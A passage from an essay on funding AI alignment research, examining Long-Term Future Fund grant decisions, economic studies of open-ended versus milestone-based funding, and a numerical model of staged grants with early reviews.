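
### Stated outputs and funding decisions

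The five alignment grants below come from the Long-Term Future Fund's August 2019 payout report, its May 2021 report, and its grants from 2022 to early 2023. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was then working on alignment theory.

| Grantee | Sum | Proposal | Managers' main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Lynn, 2019 | $23,000 | A year of improving technical skills, with projects still undecided | Talent, altruism and useful past work |
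| Alexander Siegenfeld, 2019 | $20,000 | Research on modelling complex systems at several scales, with a paper for MIRI researchers to evaluate | Promising direction, technical ability, a MIRI researcher's recommendation |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu, 2021 | $2,491 | A paper or blog post on how altruism evolved | Well-chosen question, good impression in conversation, small sum |
| John Wentworth, 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test whether AI systems form the same abstractions as people | Excellent past work, praise from other researchers, exciting project |
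| Kaarel Hänni and three others, 2022–23 | $167,480 | Extending a method for detecting dishonesty in AI systems | Reasonable ideas, decent earlier output, strong references |

Lynn had the least definite plan. Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended the grant, was "not yet clear on what projects" Lynn would pursue, but thought the result was likely to be very valuable. Zhu knew Lynn unusually well because Lynn was living with him at the time. Zhu disclosed this and included a second manager's opinion. An applicant no manager has met can't count on that kind of confidence.

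Carauleanu was nearly a stranger, and did promise a paper. But Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, thought the choice of question showed good research taste, and didn't cite the paper as a reason for funding. The proposal therefore helped mainly as evidence about Carauleanu. Hubinger would have funded Wentworth even without finding the project exciting, because he wanted researchers with a strong record to have "a sort of tenure".

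Hänni's team proposed something close to the deception detector in the invented applications. Thomas Larsen, the manager who assessed it, noted that the application wasn't very specific, although the team had posted a list of ideas online. He thought the two best ideas were reasonable to try, but expected most of the benefit to come from better ideas the team would have during the project. References from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, who had helped develop the original method, made him much more enthusiastic. The fund committed $167,480 to a plan less detailed than the 240-word invented application for $40,000.

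Listing outputs doesn't necessarily make a project definite. David Manheim's group received $80,000 after promising a series of posts, a survey of AI safety experts and an interactive model of the risks. Oliver Habryka still found the project "quite high-level and vague". His best guess was that the grant would give some promising researchers more time to think.

One manager, Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, liked that Josh Jacobson's plan and milestones focused on producing something concrete quickly. However, Jacobson's project was a study of practical ways to protect people and make them more productive, such as improving air quality or preparing for earthquakes, rather than alignment research.

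All these applicants succeeded, so their cases can't show how many others failed because of vague plans. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, Asya Bergal listed her reasons for rejecting applications that weren't obvious misfits. Most often she thought the project wouldn't be valuable enough even if done well, and less often she lacked evidence that the applicant would do it well. Her examples included unimportant questions, unpromising ways of answering them, and solutions that missed the real bottleneck. She didn't mention missing milestones. A precise plan can make rejection easier, since a fund manager can only object to a method that the applicant has described.

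Zhang (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, put more weight on the applicant. Zhang thought most rejections of projects that managers had seriously considered were due to the applicant's general ability or fit with the project, though poor vetting by the managers could also be to blame. Zhang and Bergal may have been describing some of the same applications. Zhang gave the example of someone with a poorly scoped research project who might be an amazing operations hire, and Bergal could have rejected the same person because the project wasn't valuable enough.

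In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published fictional grant applications, based on combinations of real ones, to show what it would fund at different budgets. With only $100,000 to spend over six months, it might have given $55,000 to a highly recommended computer science graduate to spend a year investigating new ways that advanced models fail. The description listed no paper or other output. The fund would have needed a budget of about $7.5 million to give $85,000 to another graduate, whose earlier grant for learning about machine learning safety had led to no substantial results.

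By contrast, Tegan McCaslin received a third grant, of $80,401, mainly because manager Daniel Eth liked the work from the first two: one finished report comparing bird and primate brains and a draft of another. Eth still wanted McCaslin to share unfinished work more widely, to get more feedback and attract readers.

Habryka had a similar concern about AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers. He thought it a very positive sign that everyone at its second camp had produced a write-up, code or something similar. But he saw no comments on the work from alignment researchers, so he wasn't sure the participants had received any feedback on their research directions.

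### Fixed targets and exploration

Testing whether stated outputs help the research itself would require comparing similar grants with and without them. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at the outcomes of 23 LTFF grants worth $803,650 but didn't compare them this way. At least two years after the fund made the grants, 11 had gone as well as expected or better, three had disappointed and three had failed. Sempere found very little information about the other six.

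That gives a success rate of 48% for all 23 grants, or 65% for the 17 with a verdict. Neither figure is very reliable, because Sempere relied mostly on quick searches of Google and two online forums. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have work that was unpublished or hard to find. If they had said in advance what they would publish and where, Sempere could at least have checked whether they had done so.

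Sempere also found that people did significantly better when they already had experience of the kind of work they proposed. This would complicate any comparison of plans, because experienced researchers may write more definite plans and also get better results, without the plans causing the results.

Economists have better data on scientists with more money and time. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compares 73 investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with winners of early-career prizes who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. HHMI supported a person for five years, was fairly lenient at the first review, and phased out its funding if it didn't renew. NIH grants usually lasted three to five years and paid for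 a particular project, and scientists with poor results struggled to renew them.

The economists weighted the comparison group so that its members' earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. The HHMI scientists also published more flops, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

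Even with the weighting, HHMI may have spotted promise that didn't show in the scientists' publications. HHMI also gave its investigators more money and prestige, so patience may not explain the whole difference. The investigators were outstanding scientists with their own laboratories and five years to recover from a bad idea. Their success supports Hubinger's case for giving Wentworth something like tenure, but it is little evidence of how a newcomer would do with six months.

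Florian Ederer and Manso tested the effect of patience more directly in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), a laboratory experiment. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, and could either fine-tune the strategy they had inherited or search for a better one. The best location was near a school, but people who searched for it risked earning less at first. By the end, about 40% of participants who were paid a share of every round's profits were selling at the school, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and 80% of those paid a share of only the last ten rounds' profits.

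Open-ended funding is the closest grant equivalent to the fixed wage, which did better than rewarding every round's results but worse than ignoring early failure and rewarding later success. A funder who withholds the next payment until the grantee gets a good result in month two is rewarding every round's results, which was the least successful of the three schemes.

Ederer and Manso also found that people explored less when they could be dismissed for low early profits, and that a payment on dismissal reduced this effect. The hypothetical applicant who offered to return $18,000 after a poor score would lose three months' income by reporting it honestly. A funder could reduce the temptation to hide bad news by letting the applicant keep one month's salary, $6,000. The comparison is limited because participants saw their lemonade stand's profit after every round, while an alignment researcher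 may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good.

Some funders of risky research do use detailed milestones. In *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney describe how programme directors at ARPA-E, the US government's agency for high-risk energy research, reviewed each project's progress every quarter and could change its milestones or budget or end it early. This oversight requires technical staff with time to follow each project, which the LTFF never had. Goldstein and Kearney had no comparable group of projects without milestones, so they couldn't measure whether the milestones themselves improved the research.

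The terms of a grant may matter less than funders and applicants think. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics how hypothetical grants would change their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on people without tenure. The effects were small overall, and Myers and Tham suspected that a grant's terms influence who applies more than how they work. The survey didn't observe actual behaviour, but independent alignment researchers also lack tenure, so a few extra months of funding may not make them much more willing to take risks.

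The evidence counts against funders making a researcher's income depend on good early results, but not against a written plan that the researcher is free to change.

### What an early review is worth

Suppose a funder has $600,000, each project costs $60,000, and one project in five is good. If the funder pays for ten projects in full, two will be good on average. It could instead pay each project $20,000 first and the other $40,000 only if the work passes a review. Stopping some projects early leaves money to start others, but the review will also stop some good ones.

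If s is the share of good projects that pass and f the share of bad ones, the average cost of each project the funder starts is

$20,000 + $40,000 × (0.2s + 0.8f)

Dividing $600,000 by that cost gives the number of projects started. Multiplying the result by 0.2s gives the number of good projects finished.

| Review | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Projects started | Good projects finished |
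|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full grants) | 100% | 100% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Accurate | 90% | 20% | 17.9 | 3.2 |
| Weak | 50% | 40% | 16.3 | 1.6 |
| Lenient | 90% | 70% | 12.1 | 2.2 |
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 22.1 | 2.2 |

An accurate review yields 60% more good projects for the same money, while a weak one leaves the funder worse off than no review. Staged grants beat full grants only if s, the share of good projects that pass the review, is greater than about 0.38 + 0.62f, where f is the share of bad projects that pass. For instance, if 40% of bad projects pass, more than about 63% of good ones must pass.

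About as many good projects finish under the lenient review as under the strict one, even though the lenient review lets most of the bad ones through. The lenient review also requires ten fewer projects at the start. A small fund that doubts its own judgement should therefore probably stop only the projects that have clearly gone wrong.

These figures assume that the funder can find enough equally promising applicants. With the accurate review, it needs about 18 instead of ten, and the extra eight will probably come from lower on its list. If only one in ten of the extra projects is good, the total falls from 3.2 to about 2.6, which is still more than two.

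The calculation also assumes that reviews cost nothing. If each one costs $2,000, the accurate review's total falls only to about 3.0, but a small fund may run out of managers' time before it runs out of money. Slow decisions also hurt grantees. Someone who waited the LTFF's median of 29 days for the second payment would go about a month without pay in the middle of a six-month project.

The calculation assumes that a stopped project is worth nothing, which is the assumption that fits exploratory research worst. The mathematician who disproved the planned theorem in week three had already produced a useful result. The calculation also assumes that the first two months of work reveal something about the other four. That's reasonable for testing a deception detector, where the first score arrives early. In conceptual work, a good project and a bad one may both consist of half-formed definitions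 after two months, so the weak review is a more realistic guess.

Nobody seems to have measured how accurate such reviews are for small alignment grants. In the 2020 session, an LTFF manager said they weren't aware of any rejected application that had turned out really well. But they hadn't checked systematically, and would only have heard about projects that someone else had funded. A funder that stops projects at month two similarly won't see what they would have achieved. It could find out by continuing to fund a few randomly chosen projects that fail the review.

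Jacobson's grant is an example of staging. He asked for $106,000 for a year. The committee thought the sum relatively large and wasn't sure the project would succeed in the longer term, so it offered $53,000 at first and another $53,000 if he submitted a satisfactory progress report after six months. The LTFF covered half of each payment and set aside its share of the second in advance, which removes the risk of the fund spending the money elsewhere before the report arrives.

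The LTFF more often funded a person in stages. Its six-month trial grants work like the $20,000 first payment, but on a larger scale. The fund pays for the whole first project, but it can judge six months of work before committing more money.

Alexander Turner, who works on alignment theory, received $30,000 from the fund in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. In 2019 Habryka thought Turner's work on limiting AI systems' side effects was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and he relied on other researchers' enthusiasm for it. By September 2020 he was still sceptical, but Turner's results had made him substantially more open to the approach. The fund later approved $220,000 for another year of research. Habryka explained these grants by pointing to the quality of Turner's work and other researchers' opinions of it. He did not mention any target that Turner had met or missed.
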